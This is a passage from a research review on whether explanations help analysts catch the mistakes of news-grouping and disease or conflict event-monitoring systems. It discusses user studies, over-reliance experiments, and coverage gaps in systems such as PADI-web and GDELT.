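The analyst first reads why the articles were linked. A good display would name the late follow-up on the plant as the article that linked the depot reports to Monday's group, so the analyst would know not to assume that the dates and sites match. If the display shows only a similarity score, or a fluent sentence about what the articles have in common, the analyst can't use it to rule out a false merge. The naval stories give this step some support, since people in them coped better with a tool's errors when they knew how the tool worked.

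Next, the analyst opens the articles most and least similar to the rest of the group. In the worked example, the depot reports were further from the group's centre than the plant reports, so these two articles would be about different explosions. If the analyst chose two articles at random, they would be about the same explosion 49% of the time.

Opening one article from each end of the list is important because the three least similar articles would all be about the depot and would agree with one another. An analyst who read only those might decide that the group was fine and just needed a new title. The interviews and the experience of Springer Nature's editors with topic excerpts both support opening sources, but the choice of which articles to open is an inference. In a real group, the least similar article might just be a photo caption or an opinion piece.

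The analyst then compares the date, place and people in the two articles. Some differences are much stronger evidence of a false merge than others, as these invented examples show.

| Detail | Plant report | Depot report | Could both describe one event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the explosion | Monday | Thursday | Only if one report is wrong |
| Site | Chemical plant | Fireworks depot | Possibly, if the sites are next to each other |
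| Owner | Chemical company | Fireworks importer | Possibly, if both used the same site |
| People injured | Nine | Eight | Easily, because early counts change |
| Officials quoted | Mayor, fire chief | Mayor, fire chief | Yes, but they would comment on any explosion in the city |

The date must be the day of the explosion, not the day of publication, because the late follow-up on the plant may have appeared on the same day as the depot reports. The analysts in Hepenstal and colleagues' study described similar comparisons. They looked for contradictions and corroboration, and one got past an impasse by removing information that was "from a different jigsaw". The definition of an event determines which details to compare.

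Finally, the analyst decides what to change:

- **Split** the group into twelve articles and eight, keeping the late follow-up with the plant.
- **Merge** either part with any other group about the same explosion, such as one on the plant's evacuation.
- **Relabel** the depot reports, which should no longer have the label "chemical accident".

The analyst also needs to correct the alert so that anyone who received it knows there were two separate explosions. An office that wants broader groups could instead keep the articles together under a new title. Before recording an important judgement, the analyst could ask a colleague to argue against it, as the defence analysts did.

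### What happens to a correction

An analyst who notices a mistake may assume that the system will learn from it. In the first study in *Designing for the Human in the Loop* (Renner, 2020), 178 people used a simple program that classified emails. Explanations frustrated them if they could not give feedback. Many of those who could not give feedback still expected the program to correct an email it had mislabelled. A news system that explains its groups should therefore accept corrections or make clear to analysts that it will not learn from them.

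Even an accepted correction may not last, because EMM keeps regrouping the news. If the late follow-up is grouped with the depot reports again, the linking rule could rejoin the two explosions. To prevent this, the system would have to store the split as what researchers call a "cannot-link" constraint and apply it each time it regroups the news.

Much of the relevant research concerns topic models that users can edit. In a 2018 study by Smith and colleagues, also included in Renner's thesis, people edited ten topics drawn from Twitter complaints about airlines. They most often made simple edits to individual words, and generally found these edits the most useful. The study found that people notice whether the system makes the edits they asked for and whether anything else changes unexpectedly.

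A follow-up study compared three versions of the software. Participants disliked slow updates most, followed by edits that the system did not carry out as expected. They disagreed about unexpected changes, which some liked because they brought up interesting information. Analysts might mind such changes more if a colleague had already cited the group that changed.

*Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* (Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2019) measured how closely three systems followed such edits. The test used 7,000 Guardian articles in fourteen categories and a simulated user that tried to focus each topic on its main category. One system used constraints, which penalise the model for assigning words against the user's instructions. The other two used informed priors, which change the probability the model gives a word or topic before it processes the articles, and differed in how they fitted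 the model.

For edits to single words, the control score is the distance a word moved in the topic's ranking, divided by the distance it should have moved. A score of 1 means that the word moved exactly as far as the user asked, and a negative score means that it moved in the opposite direction. Scores for other edits are calculated differently but also reach 1 when the system fully carries out the edit. The reported scores are averages over 100 simulated edits of each kind.

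| Edit | Constraints | Priors, fitted by sampling | Priors, fitted by approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two topics | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Remove an article | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Add a word | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Split a topic | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Change the word order | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Merging worked almost perfectly, but splitting, which an analyst needs after a false merge, was less reliable. The merge score only measures whether the new topic's words came from the two old ones, so even a mistaken merge could score 1.

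In one test, the user wanted to add "injustice" to a topic about law, where it ranked 1,035th. The constraint system raised it only to 631st, because the word did not appear often enough in the articles to rank higher. If the user expected it to come first, it moved 404 of the 1,034 places needed, for a control score of about 0.39. The system that used priors and sampling put the word first, as the user had asked.

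However, a system that follows users' requests closely can create topics that the articles do not support. When a simulated user asked for new topics based on random words, the two systems with priors created such topics and had control scores of 0.98 and 1.00. The constraint system scored only 0.08, but it generally produced more coherent topics because it could not stray as far from the articles. Kumar and colleagues leave open how a system should tell users that their requests conflict with the data. Before carrying out an analyst's merge, a news system could warn that the two groups give different dates for the explosion.

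Groups of articles are in one way easier to edit than topics, because software can move an article between groups exactly as the analyst asks. Deciding what else should change is harder. After the analyst splits the two explosions into separate groups, the system can safely keep them apart, but raising the similarity threshold for the whole system would cause false splits elsewhere. A correction may also suit only some users, since an insurer and a health agency may want different groups.

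*A User-Centered, Interactive, Human-in-the-Loop Topic Modelling System* (Fang, Alqazlan and colleagues, 2023) lists tracking changes and comparing models as remaining difficulties with editable topic models. The system it describes lets users record every step and compare the results. If a news system kept a similar record, an analyst who had to defend Thursday's alert could show how the twenty articles were grouped that day, how the group was later split, and which two dates made the split necessary.

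## Do explanations help people catch the system's mistakes?

The best test would be to give working analysts a news system with known mistakes, show explanations to half the analysts, and count the mistakes each half caught. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) came closest to this in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, with 23 intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security.

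The analysts had about an hour to search news from the fictional city of Vastopolis for a terrorist plot that nobody had noticed for five months. They then wrote a 250-word report on the plot and the group behind it. Some articles were red herrings that together told a believable but wrong story. The analysts used READIT, software that groups articles, titles each group and summarises its most representative articles.

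Eleven analysts used a full version of READIT and twelve used a basic one. Both versions showed the groups, the summaries, a timeline, and a grid in which darker squares marked more similar groups. Only the full version had

- the complete articles,
- a chart of topics, with filters for topic and place,
- numerical scores for keywords and for the similarity between groups, and
- a datasheet on the training data, its possible biases and the software's accuracy.

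These extra features came from the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), which turns the nine tradecraft standards of Directive 203 into questions about software. The question for the standard on alternatives is how well the system can identify and assess other plausible results. Users answer each question on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), so totals run from 9 to 36. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team set a target rating for each standard and then designed features to reach it.

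| Measure | Scale | Full version | Basic version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total | 9–36 | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.002 |
| Credibility | 1–7 | 5.39 | 4.44 | 0.033 |
| Trust | 1–7 | 5.11 | 4.42 | 0.119 |
| Report quality | 1–5 | 2.82 | 3.33 | 0.505 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions really had the same effect.

The scorecard result is clear but not very informative, because the rating form described the relevant feature next to each question. For the question on alternatives, the form described the basic version of READIT as "not able to show alternative results", and analysts gave it an average of 1.25, which they could have done without opening the software. The credibility result is weaker than it looks, because the paper compares the two versions of READIT on 22 measures, and chance alone would produce about one p-value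 below 0.05.

Report quality matters most, but 23 analysts are far too few to measure how the extra features affected it. The features could plausibly have lowered the average score by as much as two points or raised it by as much as one. If the scores were whole numbers, the published average and spread for the full version fit only one set of results: five analysts scored 1, one scored 2, one scored 4 and four scored 5. With the basic version, four or five of the twelve scored 5. So analysts mostly either found the plot or missed it, and about the same number found it with each version. A study would need about 50 analysts per version to have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference.

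A larger study with the same design would still have two problems. The full version added explanations and original articles together, so nobody could tell which had helped. READIT also gives no answer that an analyst could wrongly accept, so the experiment measured whether analysts found a plot, which is related to but different from catching the software's mistakes.

One of the extra features, a topic chart, may even have hindered the analysts. In pilot tests, non-analysts assumed that the chart's largest bubbles were the most important, but size showed only how frequent a topic was. That is a bad assumption when looking for a plot that everyone has missed. The researchers explained the chart in a training video but did not check whether the analysts understood it.

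In a larger experiment in the same paper, 146 airport security officers judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The software was right on only about 56% of the difficult pairs, so the officers had many mistakes to catch. Half of the officers used a version with features based on the scorecard, such as a confidence level and a page of details. They trusted the software more than the other officers did (4.62 against 4.18 out of 7) and took two seconds longer over each decision, but they were right 77% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. The true gain is probably between zero and about five percentage points.

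People can also come to trust a system without seeing whether it works. Cohen and colleagues showed 43 online participants a video of an early design for READIT, which they could not try themselves. Those who saw the design with more explanatory features trusted it more, although they could not check whether its results were right. The high trust ratings that Keith and colleagues collected for their narrative maps could have arisen the same way.

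### Displays for following the news

*Investigating the Combination of Bag of Words and Named Entities Approach* (Mohd and Bashaddadh, 2014) compared three ways to describe a group of news articles. The software, iEvent, labelled each group with its most frequent words, its most frequent names, or both. Five journalists and five journalism students used all three displays on 1,468 CNN stories from 1998, which the software had divided into 57 groups. In one task, they read a summary of a topic and looked for the matching group. In the other, they opened a group and picked its topic from a list of twenty.

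| | Words | Names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to find the right group | 13 min 45 s | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 35 s |
| Average time to identify the topic correctly | 4 min 50 s | 4 min 41 s | 4 min 22 s |

Most participants preferred the display with both words and names, and 90% said it helped them identify topics. But the number of correct answers did not differ significantly between displays. Participants identified the right topic in 50 of 60 attempts and found the right group in 59 of 60, so a better display could hardly have improved the group result. In an earlier study of iEvent, words worked better for identifying a topic and names worked better for finding a group.

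The researchers deliberately included some bad groups, with F1 scores as low as 51%, but they do not report whether anyone noticed. They mention that highlighted terms such as "Merge" and "Texas" sometimes drew participants to a group on the wrong topic. In the port-city group, "explosion" and the mayor's name could do the same.

A newer system, described in *Human-Centered AI for Exploring Global Framing Patterns in Climate Disaster News* (Reiter and Rudisch-Sommer, 2026), groups articles about the same disaster so that users can compare how newspapers in different regions report it. An AI-written explanation of the differences appears only when the user opens a panel. Ten people used the system to analyse one article, compare two, and then look for patterns across regions.

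Participants identified the framing correctly 60% of the time with one article and 100% of the time in the other two tasks. Their justifications stayed at 60–70% of the maximum score even when all their answers were correct. They usually formed their own view first and opened the panel to confirm or refine it, but they relied on it much more when looking for patterns across regions. They rated the explanations 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness.

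Every participant had the panel, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of seeing articles side by side. Reiter and Rudisch-Sommer think the side-by-side views had most of the effect. Having people form a view before they see an explanation seems sensible, because seeing it earlier can anchor their judgement. But in news monitoring, an analyst who suspects nothing has no reason to open the panel.

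### Finding out that a classifier is bad

Some of the best results for explanations come when people judge a whole classifier instead of one output. LIME showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on message headers, and its developers then tested whether ordinary people could use such explanations to avoid the classifier.

Researchers trained two classifiers on the same newsgroup messages, but removed many of the headers and names by hand before training the second. The first was more accurate on newsgroup messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but much less accurate on web pages about Christianity and atheism, which contain no such headers (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers who knew nothing about machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers for a few messages. Most chose the second, which did better on the web pages, although the usual accuracy figure favored the first.

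People chose even better when a program selected the messages so that their explanations covered as many of the important words as possible. An agency considering buying a topic classifier could likewise look at explanations for a varied set of articles. It would learn less from ten explanations that all highlight "outbreak" than from ten that also highlight a newspaper's name or an invitation to subscribe.

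In another experiment, crowd workers marked words that the original classifier should ignore, and the developers retrained it without those words. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the classifier did much better on the web pages. The workers had never seen those pages, but they could tell that words such as "Posting" have nothing to do with atheism.

The developers also trained an image classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its decisions, two of them wrong, and then showed the same decisions with the important parts of each picture highlighted.

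| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is one of the few experiments in which explanations rightly lowered trust in a flawed system. But the conditions favoured the explanations. The students had taken a course in machine learning, the flaw was easy to recognise once highlighted, and no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without highlights. Still, the LIME paper cites an earlier study in which people looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes without noticing what was wrong with it, so more time with the raw examples may not be enough to reveal a flaw.

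Explanations help less when a classifier has no single obvious flaw. Schoenegger and colleagues asked 36 people with a background in computer science to predict the decisions of programs that detect machine-written text. Participants first studied some decisions without explanations, then predicted the decisions on new texts. Next, they saw explanations for the texts they had studied and rated, out of 5, how well each one helped them understand the program's decision. Finally, they predicted the decisions on the new texts again.

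| Method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.551 | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 | 2.57 |
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 | 3.60 |

Participants rated LIME highest, so a developer who relied on their preferences would have chosen it, but it was the only method that made them significantly worse at the task. The researchers suspect this was partly because LIME listed only ten words, while SHAP scored every word. No group repeated the task without explanations, so the experiment can't rule out effects of practice or tiredness, but the other two groups did not get worse. The words that identify a disease outbreak are more obvious than those that identify machine-written text, so analysts might do better with topic labels.

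### Accepting wrong answers

Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, is rejecting a correct output. A display that simply makes people agree with the system more often reduces under-reliance and increases over-reliance. When the system is better at the task than people are, their average accuracy then rises, even if they catch fewer of its mistakes.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes an experiment in which crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with different kinds of help from a classifier that was right 87% of the time.

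| Help shown with the review | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The label and the classifier's accuracy | 74.6% |

The highlighted words raised accuracy by more than ten points, but this is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks. The workers could do no better than guess on their own, so almost anything that made them agree with the classifier would have helped. Accepting every label would have given them 87% accuracy. With highlighted words they accepted 78.7% of the labels, and the two percentages together imply that they accepted about 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the incorrect ones.

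Highlighting random words also made workers accept more labels, though not as many as highlighting the real ones (73.4% against 78.7%). Telling workers that the classifier was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss between two answers, also made them accept more. This second effect disappeared when the researchers added that the classifier was "correct 5 out of 10 times". A news system that displays "confidence 70%" could likewise add "about 3 in 10 labels like this one are wrong", if someone has checked that this is true.

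*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), a later experiment, used software about as accurate as the participants, so that blind agreement would gain them little. About 100 crowd workers per version judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school entrance exam. For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the software 84%. People who saw the software's answer with a confidence score reached 89%. When highlighted words were added, they reached 88%, which was not significantly different from 89%.

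That average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the software's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and exam questions when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person did not raise overall accuracy either, so better explanations would not necessarily solve the problem.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the two likeliest answers. In a pilot study, people over-relied on the software less with this display than with one that highlighted evidence for a single answer. The researchers then built a version that showed both sides only when the software was unsure. People agreed less with its uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. For the port-city group, a two-sided display would put "explosion" and the city's name on one side and "chemical plant" and "fireworks depot"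 on the other. This seems worth trying, although the experimental support is only modest.

#### Explanations from language models

Language models can write a persuasive paragraph for any answer, including a wrong one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers with and without explanations, and with and without sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. The table shows how often participants answered correctly when the model was wrong.

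| Shown with the wrong answer | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sources only | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Neither | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% |

Participants with an explanation alone did worse than those with no help. Sources helped, apparently because people read them. Participants spent significantly longer on the task when they had sources, especially if the answer was wrong, and many wrote that they had checked the sources. But adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the benefit. This makes the READIT experiment harder to interpret, because its full version combined explanations with original articles, and the articles may have helped while the explanations hurt.

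Even when participants saw only the sources, more than two thirds of their answers in these cases were wrong. The participants were not professional analysts, who would probably check more carefully. Newer models make fewer mistakes than those of 2025, but the table shows how people respond to the mistakes they see, and better models will not necessarily improve that.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, reasoning that a sceptical user is more likely to read critically and may otherwise reject a correct answer. A news system would then explain an alert to an analyst who is about to dismiss it, but not to one who has already accepted it. The system would first need a reliable way to measure the analyst's trust.

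Experiments also need to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it comes with. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this by revealing the prediction and the explanation at different stages of the same decision. It concludes that the right kind of support depends on the task, and that researchers should measure recovery from the AI's errors rather than rely on ratings of confidence and trust. READIT's researchers could have used this design by having analysts draft a conclusion from the groups alone, then showing them the similarity scores, and then the full articles.

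### When checking costs less than redoing the task

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that these results are mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. When software labels a review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it, a person still has to read the whole review to check the label. In contrast, a sentence from a trusted source that answers a factual question lets the person check the software's answer directly.

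Fok and Weld list 29 experimental comparisons. In five, people with explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone, and in all five the explanation allowed verification. In another 21, they did not. The other three were unclear because people had done as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results.

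Their argument covers only decisions about single answers, so it does not conflict with LIME's success in exposing a bad classifier. They even argue that, for single answers, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to how the system reached its answer. For example, a table of the date and site of the explosion in each article could reveal the port-city merge, even though the linking rule did not use dates or sites.

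In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people. They suggest that over-reliance is often a choice. People compare the effort of checking with the effort of doing the task themselves and the ease of accepting the answer. If checking an explanation takes about as long as doing the task, many will accept the answer without checking.

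Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The route reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, of 50 by 50 squares, because following a line is much easier than searching a maze that size. It made no difference on small and medium mazes. The researchers had expected an effect on the medium mazes too, so doing the task may have to be considerably harder than checking the answer before people change their behaviour.

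In later experiments, routes that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more than routes written as "left, up, right", which participants had to translate back onto the maze. Over-reliance also fell when correct answers earned more money. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

The analyst's choice can be written as a rule. A check is worth making if

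c < p × d × L

where c is the time it takes, p is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the share of wrong outputs the check would catch, and L is the time lost if a mistake gets through. Suppose that 5% of groups are false merges and that correcting a published report takes four hours. An unchecked group then costs 0.05 × 240 = 12 minutes on average. Reading all twenty articles at a minute each would take 20 minutes, so a busy analyst would sensibly skip it. Looking down a list of dates and sites might take one minute and catch 80% of false merges, which would save almost ten minutes on average.

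For a group that nobody will cite, a mistake might waste only 20 minutes. The average loss is then one minute, and even the one-minute check isn't worth making. These figures are invented, and p and d are hard to know in practice, but the rule shows why a reassuring explanation can do harm. The explanation makes the analyst think p is lower without making the check any quicker or better, so the analyst checks less often.

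By the same reasoning, some displays for the port-city group should help more than others.

| Display | What the analyst must do to check the group | Likely value |
|---|---|---|
| "Similarity 0.83" | Read the articles | Very low |
| Highlighted shared words | Read the articles | Low |
| A fluent summary with citations | Open and compare several sources | Moderate |
| The one article that links the two stories | Open that article and one depot report | High |
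| Date, site and a quoted sentence for each article | Look for conflicts in a list | High |

None of these studies compared the five displays, so the last column is a prediction. The list of dates and sites would also need to be accurate. If a language model fills in Monday for every article, the list makes the false merge look correct, and the analyst can notice the error only from the quoted sentences. In the maze experiments, by contrast, the route shown with a wrong answer always crossed a wall.

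A single check is also less conclusive for news than for the mazes. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer right. Comparing details such as dates across news reports is better at exposing bad groups than at confirming good ones. Two reports that give different days for the explosion are strong evidence of a false merge, but twenty matching dates don't prove that a group is correct, because two explosions can happen on the same day.

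A system can also make people think before they see its answer, for example by making them wait. In an earlier study that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, such measures reduced over-reliance, but participants also accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so it will be hard to get busy analysts to accept such measures.

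## What can explanations of single outputs not show?

An analyst can only ask for an explanation of something the system displays. If the system discarded the only article about an outbreak, or never collected articles from the newspaper that printed it, the analyst has no group, label or alert to ask about. Comparisons with official records suggest that such gaps are large.

### Outbreaks that the systems missed

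*Dissemination of information in event-based surveillance, a case study of Avian Influenza* (Valentin, Boudoua and colleagues, 2023) compared PADI-web with HealthMap, another system that searches online news for disease outbreaks. Between July 2018 and June 2019, governments notified the World Organisation for Animal Health of 351 outbreaks of avian influenza, or bird flu. Two epidemiologists read the English-language articles each system found and matched the outbreaks reported in them to these notifications.

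| Found by | Official outbreaks |
|---|---|
| PADI-web only | 166 |
| Both systems | 33 |
| HealthMap only | 27 |
| Neither | 125 |

An analyst who used both systems and checked every explanation perfectly would still have missed 36% of the outbreaks. Some omissions may have been deliberate, because HealthMap's human moderators may have kept only the more unusual outbreaks. Articles in other languages may also have covered some of the 125 missed outbreaks.

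*An Evaluation Framework for Comparing Epidemic Intelligence Systems* (Arinik, Interdonato and colleagues, 2023) compared PADI-web with the expert-moderated ProMED for 2019 to 2021. PADI-web recorded 1,515 bird-flu events and ProMED 786, while the official database held 5,229. PADI-web covered the United States, France and India better than ProMED did, but it had no events from Canada, Portugal or Afghanistan, which ProMED covered well. PADI-web used 480 news outlets and ProMED used 189, with only 63 in common.

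PADI-web also recorded too many events in China. One headline it collected reported that a viral pneumonia outbreak there was "not SARS, MERS or bird flu". An explanation that highlighted "bird flu" would expose this kind of mistake, but an analyst could read every highlighted word in PADI-web without noticing that Canada was missing.

A very large collection can have the same problem. El Ouadi and Beskow (2026), in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, compared two free news collections for the first half of 2023. GDELT is a database that software compiles from news around the world, and Common Crawl News is an archive of news pages. Each had about 100 million articles, but they shared only 4,626 of about 86,000 web domains (5.4%). The real overlap is probably larger, because the comparison may have counted the same newspaper as two domains. In the paper's list of top sites, several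 of Common Crawl's domains start with "www" and none of GDELT's do.

### Uneven and late coverage

*Modelling the drivers of outbreak communication in online media news* examines which outbreaks get the most coverage. It uses PADI-web articles from the same year as the HealthMap comparison and estimates the odds that a given source reports a given outbreak. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high. These are some of its results for bird flu.

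| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Outbreak in Southeast Asia rather than Africa | 2.9 |
| Outbreak in Europe rather than Africa | 2.6 |
| Outbreak in a country where English is an official language | 1.8 |
| Outbreak in wild rather than domestic birds | 1.7 |
| International rather than local source | 3.0 |
| Specialised rather than general source | 4.4 |

The language result should be read with care because the researchers collected only English-language articles, and a few heavily reported outbreaks may explain part of the effect. Three outbreaks in India had 36, 22 and 20 sources, compared with an average of about five. For African swine fever, the other disease in the study, having English as an official language made no clear difference.

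The model also leaves out the 152 outbreaks that PADI-web missed, which matter most here, because it includes only the 199 that at least one of PADI-web's sources reported. It can therefore explain why some outbreaks got more coverage than others, but not why some got none. The same factors probably matter for both, so an analyst should treat a lack of reports from Africa as weaker evidence that nothing has happened than a lack of reports from Europe.

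Some missing events are added later. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) uses weekly downloads, collected over almost a year, of ACLED, a database of armed conflict that researchers compile by hand. For the week of 17 June 2024, the 30 June version contained 445 events and the December version contained 870. Events with more deaths entered the database sooner, and events in politically restrictive countries tended to enter it later.

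If a system compared the first count with complete figures for earlier weeks, it could report that violence had halved. The explanation "445 events, 870 expected" would accurately describe the calculation, but the fall would not be real. A better comparison would use the count the database held for each earlier week when that week was equally recent. This requires saved copies of old versions of the database, because ACLED changes an event's timestamp whenever someone edits the record.

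### Records of protests that never happened

GDELT's software also turns articles into records of who did what to whom, where and when. Researchers count these records to study protests and wars. According to *CEHA* (2024), GDELT contained 563 million events, over 400 times as many as ACLED. GDELT covers more kinds of events and a longer period, but it contains many false records.

*Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) reports major problems with the reliability and validity of GDELT and of ICEWS, a similar system that the defence company Lockheed Martin maintained. Singer's Northeastern University news article, *Study: Using Big Data to monitor societal events*, gives the main results for protests in Latin America. Only 21% of the protests in GDELT were real. ICEWS did better, but recorded some protests more than once. The two systems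 rarely reported the same protests, and ICEWS and SPEED, a database that combines software with human coding, agreed on only 10.3% of protests.

One cause of false records was the word "protest", which can also describe a politician objecting to a rival's remarks. An explanation that showed the source sentence would reveal this mistake. Duplicates are harder to notice, because five records of one march could each have an accurate explanation while the total was five times too high. An analyst would also have to check a random sample of records to discover that four in five were false.

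Later assessments also found many errors. Klimin (2026), in *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, explains that the 21% figure applies to records whose web links still worked, and cites a newer study that found about 55% accuracy across the main fields and about 20% redundant records. The 21% and 55% figures measure different things, so they don't show that GDELT became more accurate. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* describes an attempt to extract data on seven years of protests in six European countries from GDELT. The researchers had to add machine translation, new classifiers and human coding before the data could withstand scientific scrutiny.

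### A correct group of false reports

An explanation can accurately show why a system grouped some reports together without showing whether the reports are true. Suppose six newspapers report a suspected case of bird flu at the same farm. The system correctly groups the articles because the disease, farm and date match, and its explanation accurately gives that reason. Two days later, a laboratory test comes back negative and shows that there was no outbreak, even though the grouping and the explanation were both right.

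In the comparison with HealthMap, 31 of PADI-web's 230 events matched nothing on the official list. Some may have been suspected cases that tests ruled out, and others may have been real outbreaks that no government reported to WOAH. Analysts often can't tell which from the articles alone, but the sources the articles cite can help.

Valentin and colleagues traced those sources by hand. For example, a newspaper might cite a press agency, which cites a country's veterinary authority. In this chain the authority is the primary source, because it released the information first. National and local veterinary authorities made up 80% of the primary sources in the study. The information reached PADI-web within a day along 83% of the paths.

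An analyst should consider whether the articles in a group share a source. If six journalists each write their own report but all rely on the same ministry, the system's check for reprints would not detect that the six reports have one source.

PADI-web found 47 of the official outbreaks before governments notified WOAH, by up to 112 days. Tracing these early reports showed that their most common primary source was local veterinary authorities, so journalists were often repeating official announcements that had not yet reached WOAH rather than discovering outbreaks themselves.

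Valentin and colleagues suggest that software could extract the cited sources automatically and raise an alert when an article does not mention WOAH. The display for the six articles might then show "6 articles, 1 primary source: provincial veterinary authority, suspected case". An analyst who saw this would know to call the authority instead of reading five more articles.

The method assumes that journalists got their information from the sources they cite, but some articles cite no sources. An official source can also be wrong or have reasons to hide an outbreak. The 80% comes from one year of English-language news about a disease that laboratories confirm and governments report. Official sources would probably be less common in news about protests, and less trustworthy in news about a war the government is fighting.

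### Where one event ends

Checking whether a grouping is right assumes that people agree on what counts as one event. Valentin, Arsevska and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Elaboration of a new framework for fine-grained epidemiological annotation*. Veterinarians who monitor disease news professionally labelled sentences from articles as describing the current outbreak, a related earlier outbreak, an old and unrelated outbreak, or something else.

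In the first round, all the annotators chose the same label for only 29% of 132 sentences. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was 0.30, where 0 means that people agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 means that they always agree. The veterinarians disagreed mainly about whether outbreaks were current or related, because they drew the line at different distances in space and time.

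The researchers then merged those two categories and clarified the guidelines, and kappa rose to 0.71 in a later round of 83 sentences. Agreement improved partly because the veterinarians no longer had to decide where one outbreak ends and the next begins, which they had not agreed on. Other projects had used a fixed window, such as three months, but the researchers rejected this because diseases behave differently.

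Suppose bird flu appears at farm A on 1 March, at farm B, eight kilometres away, on 6 March, and at farm C, forty kilometres from both, on 25 March. A news system has to put the articles about these outbreaks into one group or several.

| Rule | Number of events |
|---|---|
| Each farm is a separate event | 3 |
| Within 10 km and 14 days | 2 |
| Within one province and one month | 1 |

No explanation can prove that one of these answers is correct, but it can give the rule the system used, for example "A and B are 8 km and 5 days apart, and the limits are 10 km and 14 days". An analyst can accept that explanation as faithful but disagree with the limits. Showing how the answer depends on the limits would also help, as in "two events, or one if the limits are a province and a month". If the system used only an embedding and a similarity threshold, there would be no such rule to give, and the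 analyst could not tell whether the system had made a mistake or had set a different boundary between events.

Disagreement between analysts also affects measured error rates. Suppose two analysts judge whether pairs of articles report the same event, and they agree on 85% of the pairs. If a system also agrees with the first analyst on 85%, a developer who used that analyst's answers as the standard would report an error rate of 15%, even though the system might be as good as the second analyst.

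What counts as a missed event also depends on definitions, as it did when WHO posted five events that South Korea's agency did not recognise. If a conflict database covers only fighting between named groups, a killing by an unidentified gang is outside its scope. Critics argue that the scope, sources and coding choices of such databases obscure patterns of instability. In *Measurement Sophistry*, Öberg (2025) defends the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which he directs, against this criticism.

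### Sampling what the system discarded

*Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025) describes how researchers used GPT to build a record of violence in Colombia from news articles. GPT identified the location correctly in 98.6% of the cases they checked, but it had trouble with articles that described several attacks. The researchers discarded 59,380 such articles, assuming that other articles had reported each attack separately. That may be true of large attacks, but a small one in a remote village might appear only in a round-up. The 98.6% accuracy rate doesn't measure how often this happened.

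The obvious way to find out is to read a random sample of the discarded articles. Suppose an analyst reads 300 and finds nothing relevant. If the true share of relevant articles among the discards is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the analyst can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the discarded articles are relevant. If the system discarded 100,000 articles, it could still have missed up to about 1,000 relevant ones.

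| Articles sampled, none relevant | 95% upper bound | Possible missed articles in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,950 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The clean sample of 300 is less reassuring when relevant articles are rare. If only 0.4% of articles are relevant, a filter that discards everything would still produce a clean sample 30% of the time. A larger sample of 3,000 articles would take 50 hours to read at a minute each, but an office could read 300 a week and combine ten weeks of results, as long as nobody changed the filter in the meantime.

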